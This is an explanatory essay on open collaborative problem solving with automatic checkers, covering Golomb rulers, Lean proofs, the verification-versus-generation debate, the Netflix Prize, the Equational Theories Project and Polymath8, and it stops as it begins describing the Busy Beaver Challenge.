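# Open collaborative problem solving with automatic checks

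## How strangers can solve a problem together without trusting each other

In open collaborative problem solving with automatic checks, somebody publishes a problem, anyone may send in a solution, and a computer program accepts or rejects each one. The participants do not need to know one another, and the organiser does not need to judge whether any of them is competent or honest. The method suits problems whose solutions are slow to find but very quick to check. Mathematicians have used it to settle millions of small questions in algebra, and programmers have used it to shrink circuits for quantum computers. Some participants now use AI agents to search for solutions.

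### A ruler with five marks

A Golomb ruler has marks at whole-number positions, with every pair a different distance apart. Radio engineers use such rulers to choose frequencies and place antennas. The rulers are easy to make unless they must be short, so a natural task is to fit five marks on the shortest ruler possible.

Suppose a mathematics club posts this task on a web page, along with a ruler to beat, which has marks at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 and a length of 15. The club is the *organiser*, the person or body that sets the problem, runs the checks and keeps the results. A *contributor* is anyone who submits work, whether a person, a team or an AI agent that somebody runs. The club also posts a *checker*, a program that accepts, rejects or scores submissions without human judgement. This checker confirms that a submission is five different whole numbers starting at 0, works out the ten distances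 between them, and rejects the ruler if any distance occurs twice. Otherwise the last mark is the score, and lower is better.

Three submissions arrive, in this order:

| Contributor | Marks | The ten distances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schoolteacher | 0, 1, 3, 8, 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12 | Valid, length 12: new record |
| A retired engineer | 0, 1, 4, 8, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Invalid: 4 occurs twice |
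| A student's AI agent | 0, 1, 4, 9, 11 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | Valid, length 11: new record |

The club applies the *best-so-far rule*: a submission replaces the current record only if the checker finds it valid and better. If the checker is correct, the record can never get worse, and a bad ruler, whether submitted carelessly or maliciously, wastes at most a fraction of a second of computing. So the club didn't need to know who the engineer was or whether the student's agent was any good.

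The agent made its ruler by moving the last two marks on the engineer's failed ruler one step to the right. It could do this because the club keeps a *public record*, the best solutions, scores and notes that anyone can read and later contributors can build on. This club's record also includes failed attempts.

The winning ruler is also proof that a five-mark ruler of length 11 exists, and anyone can check it with ten subtractions. Data that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly is called a *certificate*. The factor 83 is a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can divide 8,051 by 83 and get exactly 97.

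Certificates can be far harder to find than to check, and the gap widens quickly. The shortest ruler with 28 marks has length 585. Checking it takes 378 subtractions, while there are roughly 10^45 ways to place its 26 inner marks, though good constructions avoid trying most of them. A task has *asymmetry of verification* when its solutions are much easier to check than to find.

If the club wanted a table of short rulers for every number of marks from 5 to 30, it could open each row as a separate task and fill in the table as results came in. Splitting a problem into parts that people can work on separately and then combine is called *decomposition*, though few problems are this easy to split.

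### Proofs that a computer can check

The club's checker confirmed that the agent's ruler is valid and shorter than the others, but not that 11 is the shortest possible length. Somebody has to send a proof of that, and a short one exists for rulers with five marks.

Ten different distances on a ruler of length 10 would have to be exactly the numbers 1 to 10. Measuring 9 requires a mark at 1 or 9, and we can assume the mark is at 1 because the ruler can be flipped. Measuring 8 then requires a mark at 8, because a mark at 2 or 9 would produce a second distance of 1. The marks 0, 1, 8 and 10 already measure 1, 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so the fifth mark must supply 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its distances to 8 and 10 differ by two, so they must be either 3 and 5 or 4 and 6. The remaining two numbers also differ by two, but the distances to 0 and 1 must differ by one, so no such mark exists. A shorter ruler cannot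 measure ten different distances.

Proofs in research mathematics can run to hundreds of pages, and an organiser who had to read one from every stranger would soon give up. A *proof assistant* is software in which a person or a program writes a proof so that a computer can check every step. One example is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users mostly write with tactics, which are commands that look for the next steps of a proof or simplify an expression. According to Lean's manual, each tactic produces a fully spelled-out proof, and a small program called the *kernel*, which only checks such proofs, accepts or rejects it. A faulty tactic or a bad guess by an AI system should therefore lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq), another proof assistant, also keep the code that everyone has to trust small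 and clearly separated from the rest, a principle they call the "de Bruijn criterion".

A small kernel also makes it practical for somebody else to write a second one, and two separately written programs are unlikely to share the same bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker for Lean proofs that runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original but can still check all of mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics.

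A kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. If the club mistakenly wrote six marks instead of five in its formal statement, a correct proof of that statement would pass, but the question about five marks would stay open. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), who ran an algebra project with more than fifty contributors using Lean, say in *The Equational Theories Project* that only human review guards against such errors.

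### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Plenty of projects invite strangers to help over the internet, and most of them do not work like the ruler competition.

In *volunteer computing*, people lend their machines and the organiser's software decides what the machines do. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which began in 1996, looks for prime numbers of the form 2^p − 1 and had found 18 of them by October 2024. When a volunteer's machine reports a prime, the organiser can test that number again. A report of finding nothing is harder to check because it comes with no certificate. Proving that a long Golomb ruler is optimal depends on such reports. The volunteer network distributed.net had the best 26-mark ruler on record in October 2007, but took until February 2009 to rule out every shorter one. ZetaGrid, a project that used volunteers' computers to test the Riemann hypothesis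 on more than 10^13 cases, had no procedure for checking each case as it came in. It closed in 2005, and nobody has independently verified its result.

*Microtasks* are small paid units of work, such as labelling one image, that an organiser offers to many workers online. They are the best-known form of crowdsourcing, which *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) defines as outsourcing work to a crowd through an open call. *Automan*, an article about a system for building such work into ordinary software, reports that a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk usually pays a few cents and takes seconds, and that the requester pays only for answers they accept. Requesters are buying human judgement, which they would seldom need if a program could reliably tell a right label from a wrong one. People therefore have to do the checking, either by looking at the answers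 or by asking several workers the same question. Looking at every answer becomes impractical when there are many, and agreement doesn't always show that an answer is right, since at least two of three workers will agree even if all three guess at random between two options.

In a *prize contest*, the organiser offers a fixed sum and contributors compete for it with their solutions. Daniel and colleagues give 99designs, a marketplace for graphic design, and InnoCentive as examples. Whether the judge is a jury or a program, contestants have a reason to hide their work until the deadline. If the organiser keeps only the winning entry, nobody else benefits from what the losers learned.

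In *open collaboration on a shared record*, as in the ruler example, everyone can see an accepted solution and start from it. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project of this kind, in which more than a hundred contributors and their AI agents improved a quantum circuit. The project had a leaderboard, so it was also a competition, but unlike in an ordinary contest, newcomers could see the source of the best circuit so far, the steps that had led to it, and accounts of what had not worked.

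Because of these differences, sloppy answers on Mechanical Turk are a poor guide to what strangers will do when a program checks every submission. The success of the prime search also doesn't show that people will share their ideas, because its participants contribute only computer time.

### What Benkler explained, and what he left out

The best-known early theory of such projects is in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, by the legal scholar Benkler (2002). The economist Ronald Coase had argued in the 1930s that people organise production through markets or through firms, depending on which costs less to run. Benkler noted that the programmers who wrote Linux mostly followed neither prices nor a manager's orders, yet competed with the largest software companies. He called this third way commons-based peer production and found examples well outside software. In one,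 tens of thousands of volunteers mapped craters on Mars for NASA in sessions of about five minutes.

He argued that the total size of a job hardly matters. Three other things do:

1. The project must be modular, so that people can produce its parts independently and at different times.
2. Most of the parts must be small. A job of several thousand hours asks very little of each person if fifteen thousand people turn up, and then almost any motive will do. It helps to have some larger parts too, for the few who want to do more.
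3. Integration must be cheap. By integration Benkler meant both keeping out bad contributions and combining the good ones into a finished product.

Novels were his example of something that resists the treatment.

Benkler also argued that such projects can outdo firms because people know better than any manager what they are good at, and can choose tasks that suit them. But people also misjudge their abilities, and he noted that practically every successful project had some way of filtering the results. He listed four: review by a hierarchy, as in the Linux kernel; review by peers, as in the moderation of comments on the news site Slashdot; shared norms, as in Wikipedia's commitment to objectivity; and averaging many answers to the same question, as with the Mars craters.

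His four methods of quality control all rely on human opinion somewhere, and none uses a program to decide whether a part is correct. Even averaging, which a computer can do, combines what people thought they saw, so if most of them make the same mistake, the average will contain it. Reviewing also takes more work as the number of contributors grows. Bolan and colleagues faced this problem when they planned their project. In the earlier Polymath projects, mathematicians had worked together through blogs and wikis, and human moderators had reviewed and assembled their contributions. That could not work for more than twenty million mathematical statements, so the organisers required the proofs to be written in Lean.

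A checker makes it almost effortless to keep out bad work, which is the first half of Benkler's third condition. It probably loosens the second condition as well. It is still easier to find volunteers for small parts, but a large part no longer burdens a reviewer if its result comes with a certificate. People who overrate their abilities stop being much of a problem, since their failed attempts take up almost none of the organiser's time. The checker helps little with the rest of Benkler's account, because somebody still has to find the parts, fit them together and give people a reason to take part.

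### What an organiser has to settle

Anyone who wants to run such a project must answer a series of questions, and a bad early answer can spoil everything after it.

1. Does the problem have a fast automatic check? "Find a shorter ruler" does. "Write a good history of rulers" does not.
2. Can the problem be split, and will the solved parts add up to a solution of the whole?
3. Does the checker test what the organiser meant? If the club's program forgot to count the marks, a ruler with marks at 0 and 1 would hold the record forever.
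4. How should the competition run? The organiser has to decide what goes on the public record and when, and who gets credit for an improvement that builds on someone else's work.
5. How will contributors try to raise the score without doing the work that the score was meant to measure? This is *gaming*. One common defence is a *held-out test*, made of data that contributors cannot see or choose when they prepare a submission.
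6. What can the organiser do if no fast check exists, or if the check covers only part of what matters?
7. What does the organiser owe the contributors? *Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of them, and it can happen even when they agreed to the terms and gained something.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who receives work from an AI system, even outside a competition. People can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting its author, as long as somebody has checked that the theorem is the right one. Most code and research come with no such complete check, so the limit is *review capacity*, the amount of submitted work that qualified people can examine in a given time. AI systems can produce work much faster than people can read it.

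## Deciding whether a problem has a fast automatic check

The simplest way to find out whether a problem qualifies is to write the checker before announcing the competition. A description in plain words is enough at first. The organiser writes down what a contributor would send, such as a list of five numbers, and the steps a program would take to check it. If one of those steps requires a person's judgment, that part of the problem has no automatic check.

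*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, offers a stricter version in which two experts would each write a checker from the problem description alone. If the description is complete, anything that passes one checker will also pass the other. If the ruler club had forgotten to say that the first mark must be at 0, one expert's program might reject a ruler with marks at 2, 3, 6, 11 and 13, while the other's might subtract 2 from every mark and accept it. The club could then fix the description before the omission confused any strangers. The guide also recommends running the checker hundreds of times, because one that occasionally crashes or runs out of time will reject good work at random.

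### Five properties of an easily checked task

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, listed five properties that make a task easy to check in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He had the training of AI systems in mind, but an organiser can go through the same list:

1. *Objective truth.* Everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Nobody disputes that 11 is shorter than 12.
2. *Speed.* Checking one solution takes a few seconds at most.
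3. *Scale.* Many solutions can go through the check at the same time. A program can run on a hundred computers, while a laboratory with one wind tunnel has to test one wing after another.
4. *Low noise.* The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. *A graded score.* The check ranks solutions from worse to better, so that contributors can tell whether they are getting closer.

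The ruler task has all five. So does Wei's example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that proposes solutions and uses a program to score them, has worked on problems of this type.

An organiser can sometimes manage without all of these properties. A limit of a few seconds matters when an AI system makes millions of attempts, but a competition that receives ten submissions a day could use a check that takes an hour. In the algebra project that used Lean, each proof was either valid or not, with no graded score, but everyone could see progress in how many of the millions of statements remained unsettled. Wei similarly notes that averaging many yes-or-no results on an AI test produces a score.

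The check must also be much faster than the work itself. Adding two 900-digit numbers passes all but the last item on the list, but checking the sum takes about as long as working it out, so an organiser would gain nothing by asking strangers. Wei points out that an essay can even take longer to fact-check than to write, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it helps people would take years.

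Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and good test cases for a programming exercise. An answer key is of little use to an organiser who wants a new solution, because whoever has the key already has the answer. Test cases are more promising, because people can often say what a program should do without knowing how to write it.

Wei also conjectured that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He calls this "verifier's law". He reasons that neural networks learn from feedback, so a fast and reliable score lets them learn from far more attempts. As evidence, he points out that virtually all the popular benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them.

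That evidence is weaker than it looks, because benchmark builders choose tasks that are easy to score, which leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that much real work is unlike benchmark tasks. Its goals shift along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well. The law also applies only to "solvable" tasks, so most counterexamples don't count against it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. An organiser may reasonably expect AI agents to do well on tasks that pass the test, but an easy check doesn't guarantee that anybody will find a solution.

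### Why records are easier to check than limits

One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions, twelve fit, and a contributor can show this by submitting the positions of their centres. Suppose the central sphere is at (0, 0, 0), every sphere has a diameter of √2, and the other centres are the twelve points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. The checker computes the squared distance from each point to the origin, which is always 2, so every outer sphere touches the central one. It then finds that none of the 66 pairs of outer centres has a squared distance below 2, so no outer spheres overlap.

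Someone who claims that thirteen spheres will not fit has no arrangement to submit for checking. The claim covers infinitely many possible arrangements, so even a million failed attempts would not prove it. Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden did not publish a proof until 1953. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians have a best known arrangement but no proof that it is the largest possible.

The same difference appears whenever one person claims that something exists and another claims that it doesn't. The first can produce the thing as a certificate, while the second is making a claim about every candidate. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems are hard to solve, and that some have no short certificate when the answer is "no solution exists", but nobody has proved either belief. *Limits of Reliability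 and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly sorts the work people give to AI into tasks whose answers a computer can work out quickly, tasks whose answers are quick to check with an extra piece of information, and tasks with no efficient check.

Some claims that no better solution exists do have short certificates. Suppose a carpenter has 10 hours for sawing and 8 for painting. A chair takes two hours of sawing and one of painting, a stool takes one of sawing and two of painting, and each earns €30. Four chairs and two stools use all the time and earn €180. No plan can earn more, because every piece takes three hours in total and the carpenter has 18, so six pieces is the limit. The certificate amounts to a price of €10 for every hour of either kind of work. At that price, the time each piece takes is worth the €30 it earns, and all the available time is worth €180.

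Mathematicians call such a set of prices a dual certificate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) mention these certificates in *Variation in Verification* as a standard way to confirm the best solution in convex optimisation, a family of problems in which any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. Ruler problems and most puzzles about fitting objects together are not convex. A limit for these problems usually needs its own proof, as it did for the five-mark ruler, so the organiser does better to ask for "a ruler shorter than the current record" than for "the shortest ruler".

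### The case that checking is not generally easier

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that people overestimate how often checking is easier than doing. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces this intuition to familiar examples such as solving equations or guessing passwords. These problems are in NP, which means by definition that their solutions are easy to check, so he argues that they show only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

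His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy. For example, a program can print "hello" and then end. Checking whether someone else's program will halt can be much harder, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method works for every program. Running the program doesn't settle the question either, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

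One commenter on the post replied that people who delegate work can turn down doubtful cases. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is only a millionth of an inch over, they can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better measuring device. Similarly, if they ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one, they can ask for a different program.

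Others in the discussion thought this worked less well against an adversary who looks for submissions that are bad but seem clearly fine. A checker then has to handle every input such a person might invent. One commenter argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure. Wei's essay illustrates the problem when it says that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works. They can see whether the photos load, but not whether a stranger could read their private messages.

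The reply was that *insecurity* is usually easy to confirm once somebody points out the flaw. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, so an organiser could invite a second group of contributors to attack the first group's work. Another participant objected that fixing reported flaws one after another never shows that none are left, which is the same difficulty as in the thirteen-sphere problem.

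The two sides also disagreed about how often a flaw stays hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out. The more optimistic commenter had looked at entries in a contest for deceptive computer code and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they saw an explanation. A sceptic answered that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases even if they were common. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on a related question, how well AI models catch wrong answers when nobody points out the mistake. They had fifteen models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions, and found that stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. The models in that experiment are now old, but the result gives organisers a reason to be careful about using an AI model as the checker, since an AI model, unlike the ruler checker, could become less reliable as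 contributors improve.

Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, defends the view that evaluating is easier than producing for academic research, including research on AI alignment. An organiser can leave that general question open, because they only have to choose one problem, and they can also change what contributors have to send. Several comments on Wentworth's post suggest ways to do this:

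- Ask for the evidence along with the answer. Multiplying two large primes is easy, and checking that a number is the product of two primes is very hard, unless the contributor also sends the primes. A program that halts can likewise come with a proof that it does.
- Restrict the form of submissions. A program without loops or calls to itself always halts, so a checker can accept only programs of that kind. Many websites do something similar when they let users format text with a few simple symbols instead of HTML, the full language of web pages, in which harmful code is hard to spot.

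Both methods reject some correct submissions, such as a program whose proof is too hard for the contributor to write, or one that needs a loop.

### Slow, expensive, subjective and adversarial cases

When a problem fails the test, the organiser should find out why, because the remedies differ.

Some answers can be checked only after a delay. Mint's *Shield yourself*, an opinion column about which work AI can take over, gives the examples of whether a borrower will repay a loan and whether a medical treatment works. An organiser can collect predictions now and score them when the results come in. This is practical for a question that resolves next month, but if contributors have to wait ten years for their scores, they can hardly improve on one another's work.

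In other cases, submissions can be judged well, but doing so is expensive. Testing a new material may require a laboratory, and judging a medical summary may require a doctor. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes such expensive evaluation as a severe bottleneck for AI systems that produce many candidate answers. A cheap program may still help by removing the obviously bad submissions, so that the laboratory tests only a few. This kind of failure is also less permanent than the others, because costs can fall.

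Subjective tasks, by contrast, may have nothing for a better instrument to measure. *Good Benchmarks* rejects "make this game more fun" for this reason. Mint describes the 2006 meeting where 424 astronomers voted that Pluto was no longer a planet. They already knew a great deal about Pluto but had to settle how to use the word "planet". A program can count such votes but cannot replace them, so the organiser has to use voting or expert panels.

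Some tasks look subjective only because the organiser has not decided what they want. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" either because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether somebody has reached the goal. "Improve our website" has an unclear goal, but if the organiser decides that the front page should load in under a second on a particular phone, a program can check that by timing it.

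The outcome of other tasks depends on an opponent, such as an attacker who studies a piece of software or the other side in a negotiation. A fixed set of tests covers only what the organiser thought of, and an opponent will look for weaknesses the tests missed. For software, the organiser can ask people to submit successful attacks, which are easy to confirm. If nobody submits one, the organiser should describe the software as "not yet broken" rather than "secure".

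A task can also seem impossible to check because nobody has made a decent attempt yet. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking twelve AI models, released over three years, to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. An organiser who saw only those attempts might have given up on a task that later turned out to be checkable.

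### What the Netflix Prize left out of its score

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The company wanted better recommendations. According to Amatriain (2013), in *Big & Personal*, an account by a Netflix employee, it needed a substitute question that was easier to measure, and chose the root mean squared error, or RMSE, of the predicted ratings:

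$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{predicted}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2}$$

If three predictions are off by 0, 1 and 2 stars, the squared errors are 0, 1 and 4. Their average is about 1.67, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is about 1.29. The RMSE is higher than the plain average error of 1 because squaring gives large mistakes more weight.

This problem was close to ideal for strangers to work on because Netflix already had the true ratings, so a computer could score any number of entries to several decimal places. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an article in Caltech's magazine, explains that a public leaderboard showed teams' results on one set of ratings, the quiz set. Netflix kept the scores on a separate test set secret and would use them to pick the winner.

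Thousands of teams took part. After a year, the leading team had improved on Cinematch by 8.43 per cent with a combination of 107 algorithms, which had taken more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix examined the two best, which had errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990 on their own and 0.88 in a simple blend. Netflix's engineers still had to adapt the two algorithms, because they were built for 100 million ratings and the company had more than 5 billion, with more constantly arriving. Both went into the live service and were still there when Amatriain wrote in 2013.

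The entry that won the million dollars two years later blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of its new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work needed to run them. By then the company was also less interested in predicted ratings. Amatriain lists other things that matter in a recommendation, including novelty, variety and the viewing context.

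As a measure of how well a team predicts ratings, RMSE has all five of Wei's properties, apart from some noise because people rate films inconsistently. But it did not account for the cost of running an entry, so the rules rewarded a team for adding its two-hundredth model even if the gain was tiny. Netflix could have limited each entry's computing time or memory, which a program can measure. The work of maintaining hundreds of models is harder to score, and no checker could have predicted that the business would change.

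The prize still gave Netflix two algorithms that it used for years. But its history suggests that before opening a call, the organiser should also ask whether they would use the best-scoring entry if they knew nothing else about it. If something makes them hesitate and a program can measure it, it should go into the rules or the score. Otherwise, somebody will have to look at the winning entry before the organiser adopts it.

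### Eight tasks and the cost of a check

Here is how the test comes out for eight tasks:

| Task | What a contributor sends | What a program can confirm | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a 28-mark ruler shorter than the record | 28 numbers | All 378 distances differ, and the ruler is shorter | Yes |
| Show that no shorter 28-mark ruler exists | A formal proof | Every step of the proof | Yes, if contributors must send a formal proof; a report of a failed search is not enough |
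| Factor the product of two 1,000-digit primes | Two numbers | Their product | Easy to check, but nobody is likely to solve it |
| Make a sorting program faster | Code | Correct results on test lists, and the running time | Mostly; the tests cannot cover every list |
| Find a security hole in a program | A working attack | The attack succeeds on a test copy | Yes |
| Show that a large program has no security holes | Usually a report | Very little, unless a formal proof comes with it | Rarely |
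| Find a diet that helps people live longer | A diet | Nothing for many years | No, too slow |
| Make a game more fun | A new version of the game | It starts and doesn't crash | No, subjective |

Passing the test doesn't yet mean that opening the call is worthwhile. Most submissions may be useless, and the organiser pays to check every one. If *p* is the chance that a submission is useful, *V* is what a useful submission is worth to the organiser, and *c* is the cost of one check, then an average submission brings in more than it costs when

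$$p \times V > c$$

In this example with invented numbers, an organiser expects one submission in 1,000 to be useful and values a useful one at €500, so an average submission is worth 50 cents. The organiser can check submissions with a program for one cent each or have an expert read them for €10 each.

| | Program | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a submission | €0.50 | €0.50 |
| Cost of one check | €0.01 | €10.00 |
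| Gain or loss per submission | €0.49 gain | €9.50 loss |
| Chance of a useful submission needed to break even | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 |

The organiser can afford to let in complete strangers if a program checks the submissions, but if an expert checks them, the organiser would need to know beforehand that contributors were fairly good, which is why journals and employers care about credentials. If writing the program costs €2,000, the organiser needs about 4,100 submissions to earn that back at 49 cents each.

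The chance that a submission is useful may fall once the call is open. Suppose contributors set their AI agents to send in every idea they generate, and only one submission in 100,000 is useful. An average submission is then worth half a cent, so even the one-cent check loses money. The organiser could limit how many submissions each contributor may send, or ask contributors to run the checker on their own computers first.

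So far the calculation assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* says the most troublesome uses of AI are those where bad work is both hard to detect and expensive. To include such cases, the organiser should subtract from the gain per submission the chance that a harmful submission passes, multiplied by the damage it would do. If one submission in 10,000 passes wrongly and causes €10,000 of damage, the organiser subtracts €1 per submission, which turns a gain of 49 cents into a loss of 51 cents. It would then make sense for the expert to read only the submissions that the checker has passed. These are about 11 in every 10,000, so reading them adds roughly one cent per submission. If the expert catches the harmful ones, the gain returns to about 48 cents.

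## Splitting the problem into parts that can be worked on separately

A problem can have a fast, reliable checker and still be far too big for any one contributor. The organiser then has to split it into parts and know that the solved parts will together solve the whole. Mathematicians have done this in at least three ways. One project split its problem into millions of separate yes-or-no questions, another passed results along a chain from group to group, and a third listed every possible case and settled them in batches.

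### Twenty-two million separate questions

The Equational Theories Project, the algebra project mentioned earlier, studied operations. An operation takes two elements of a set and gives back one, as addition does with numbers. If the set is small, the operation can be written out as a multiplication table. A law is an equation that must hold for every choice of elements. For example, the commutative law is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for any operation.

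Apart from trivial variations, there are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every pair of laws, the project asked whether an operation that obeys one must also obey the other. Each law can be compared with 4,693 others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

Some implications can be proved in one line. For example, under the law x ◇ x = y ◇ z, combining any element with itself gives the same result as any other combination. This law implies the commutative law, because x ◇ y and y ◇ x both equal x ◇ x. Every true implication can be proved using only substitutions, but some of these proofs are so long that people have found them only with computers.

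To show that an implication is false, a contributor can send a table. This one has two elements, 0 and 1:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The operation is commutative, since 0 ◇ 1 and 1 ◇ 0 are both 1. But it breaks the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1. The four entries in the operation's table are therefore enough to prove that the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

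The same table also refutes many other implications. If a table obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the remaining 4,594, it refutes 100 × 4,594 = 459,400 implications. Bolan and colleagues report that a search through all 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of those tables refuted 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. Searching every table with five elements is impractical because there are about 3 × 10^17 of them.

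Just 10,657 direct proofs were enough to establish all 8.2 million true implications, because the rest followed from these by two rules. If law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. An implication also stays true when the order of the operation is reversed in both laws. Automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, could find such direct proofs very quickly. Prover9, an old one, needs at most a second to derive all the consequences of almost any law on the list. Because such programs can have bugs, the contributors translated their output into Lean, where the kernel checked it.

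The project began in September 2024. By 16 October only 362 questions remained open, fewer than 2 in every 100,000. Settling those and finishing the Lean proofs took until 14 April 2025. Perhaps two dozen of the false implications each needed their own delicate construction, and the hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

The 22 million questions were too many to assign one by one, so contributors tried their methods on whatever was still open. A method that failed on the hard questions could still answer thousands of easy ones, and Bolan and colleagues count this wide range of difficulty among the reasons for the project's success. Leaving a question unanswered also didn't affect the answers to the others. The project later asked the same questions about finite sets only, and the other answers stand even though one question and its mirror image are still open.

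### A chain that ends in one number

Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, like 11 and 13, but nobody has proved it. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70,000,000. He had not tried to make that number small, and within weeks other mathematicians were lowering it in blog comments. They soon organised the effort as Polymath8, one of the Polymath projects.

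Zhang's proof uses patterns of whole numbers, such as 0, 2, 6. Sliding this pattern along the number line gives triples such as 5, 7, 11 and 11, 13, 17. The pattern 0, 2, 4 is unsuitable because one of its three numbers is a multiple of 3 wherever it is placed. A pattern is called admissible if there is no prime that divides at least one of its numbers in every position. Zhang showed that any admissible pattern of *k* numbers contains at least two primes in infinitely many positions, provided that *k* is at least 3,500,000. Those two primes cannot be further apart than the pattern is wide, so infinitely many pairs of primes have a gap no larger than the width of the narrowest known admissible pattern of *k* numbers.

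There were therefore two ways to lower the number. Somebody could find a narrower pattern with the same *k*, or make the proof work for a smaller *k*. The value of *k* depended on how much the proof could say about how evenly the primes spread out, and Zhang had put that information together from three estimates, which he called Type I, Type II and Type III. According to Polymath (2014), in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, a collection of participants' recollections, five groups had formed by the middle of June and worked like a factory production line:

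| Group | What it improved | What it handed on | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I and II | Two of the estimates | Stronger estimates | People read the argument |
| Type III | The remaining estimate | A stronger estimate | People read the argument |
| Combinatorics | The way the estimates fit together | One statement about how evenly primes spread out | People read the argument; code later redid the calculation |
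| Sieve | The step from that statement to *k* | A smaller *k* | People read the argument; code later redid the calculation |
| Patterns | The narrowest pattern of *k* numbers | The headline number | A program tested the pattern |

Only the pattern group produced certificates that a program could check without reference to the proof. A public database recorded the narrowest known pattern for each *k* up to 5,000, and several people competed to improve its entries. In the rest of the project, readers had to find the mistakes themselves. Many were looking, and they quickly corrected slips in the blog posts and some arithmetic in a related paper by the number theorist János Pintz.

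The early gains came from narrower patterns, which brought the bound on prime gaps down to 59,470,640 with *k* unchanged. The sieve group then found the best choice for a function that Zhang's method left open, which in principle cut *k* to 34,429 and the bound to about 390,000. Four mathematicians who had worked on a similar problem contributed a simpler and stronger Type III estimate. By the end of June *k* was below 1,000, and further work on the Type I estimate brought it to 632, for which the narrowest pattern had a width of 4,680.

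The groups could work at the same time because a smaller *k* never makes the final number worse. Each group needed to know only the results the others had handed on, not how they had achieved them. Nobody had to keep the whole argument in mind during the research, and the participants were surprised when the finished paper came to 163 pages.

The next large advance came from outside the project. James Maynard, who had avoided working too close to the project because he didn't want to compete with it, returned to some of his earlier ideas and found a better sieve. It brought the number down to 600 without the new estimates that three of the groups had worked on, although these remained useful for related questions. Terence Tao, who led the project, had been reaching similar conclusions independently. Maynard then joined a second phase, which improved the calculations behind his sieve. The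 number was 252 when *Bounded gaps between primes* (Green, 2014) summarised the work for a general mathematical audience, and the project finished at 246. An organiser who rewards only improvements to the existing parts could miss a contribution like Maynard's, so it makes sense to accept a better final number however somebody reaches it.

### A list of cases with none left out

The Busy Beaver Challenge was about very simple imaginary computers called Turing machines. Each has an endless tape of cells containing 0s and 1s, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A machine with five states has a table of ten entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. An entry either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or is blank, which makes the machine stop.

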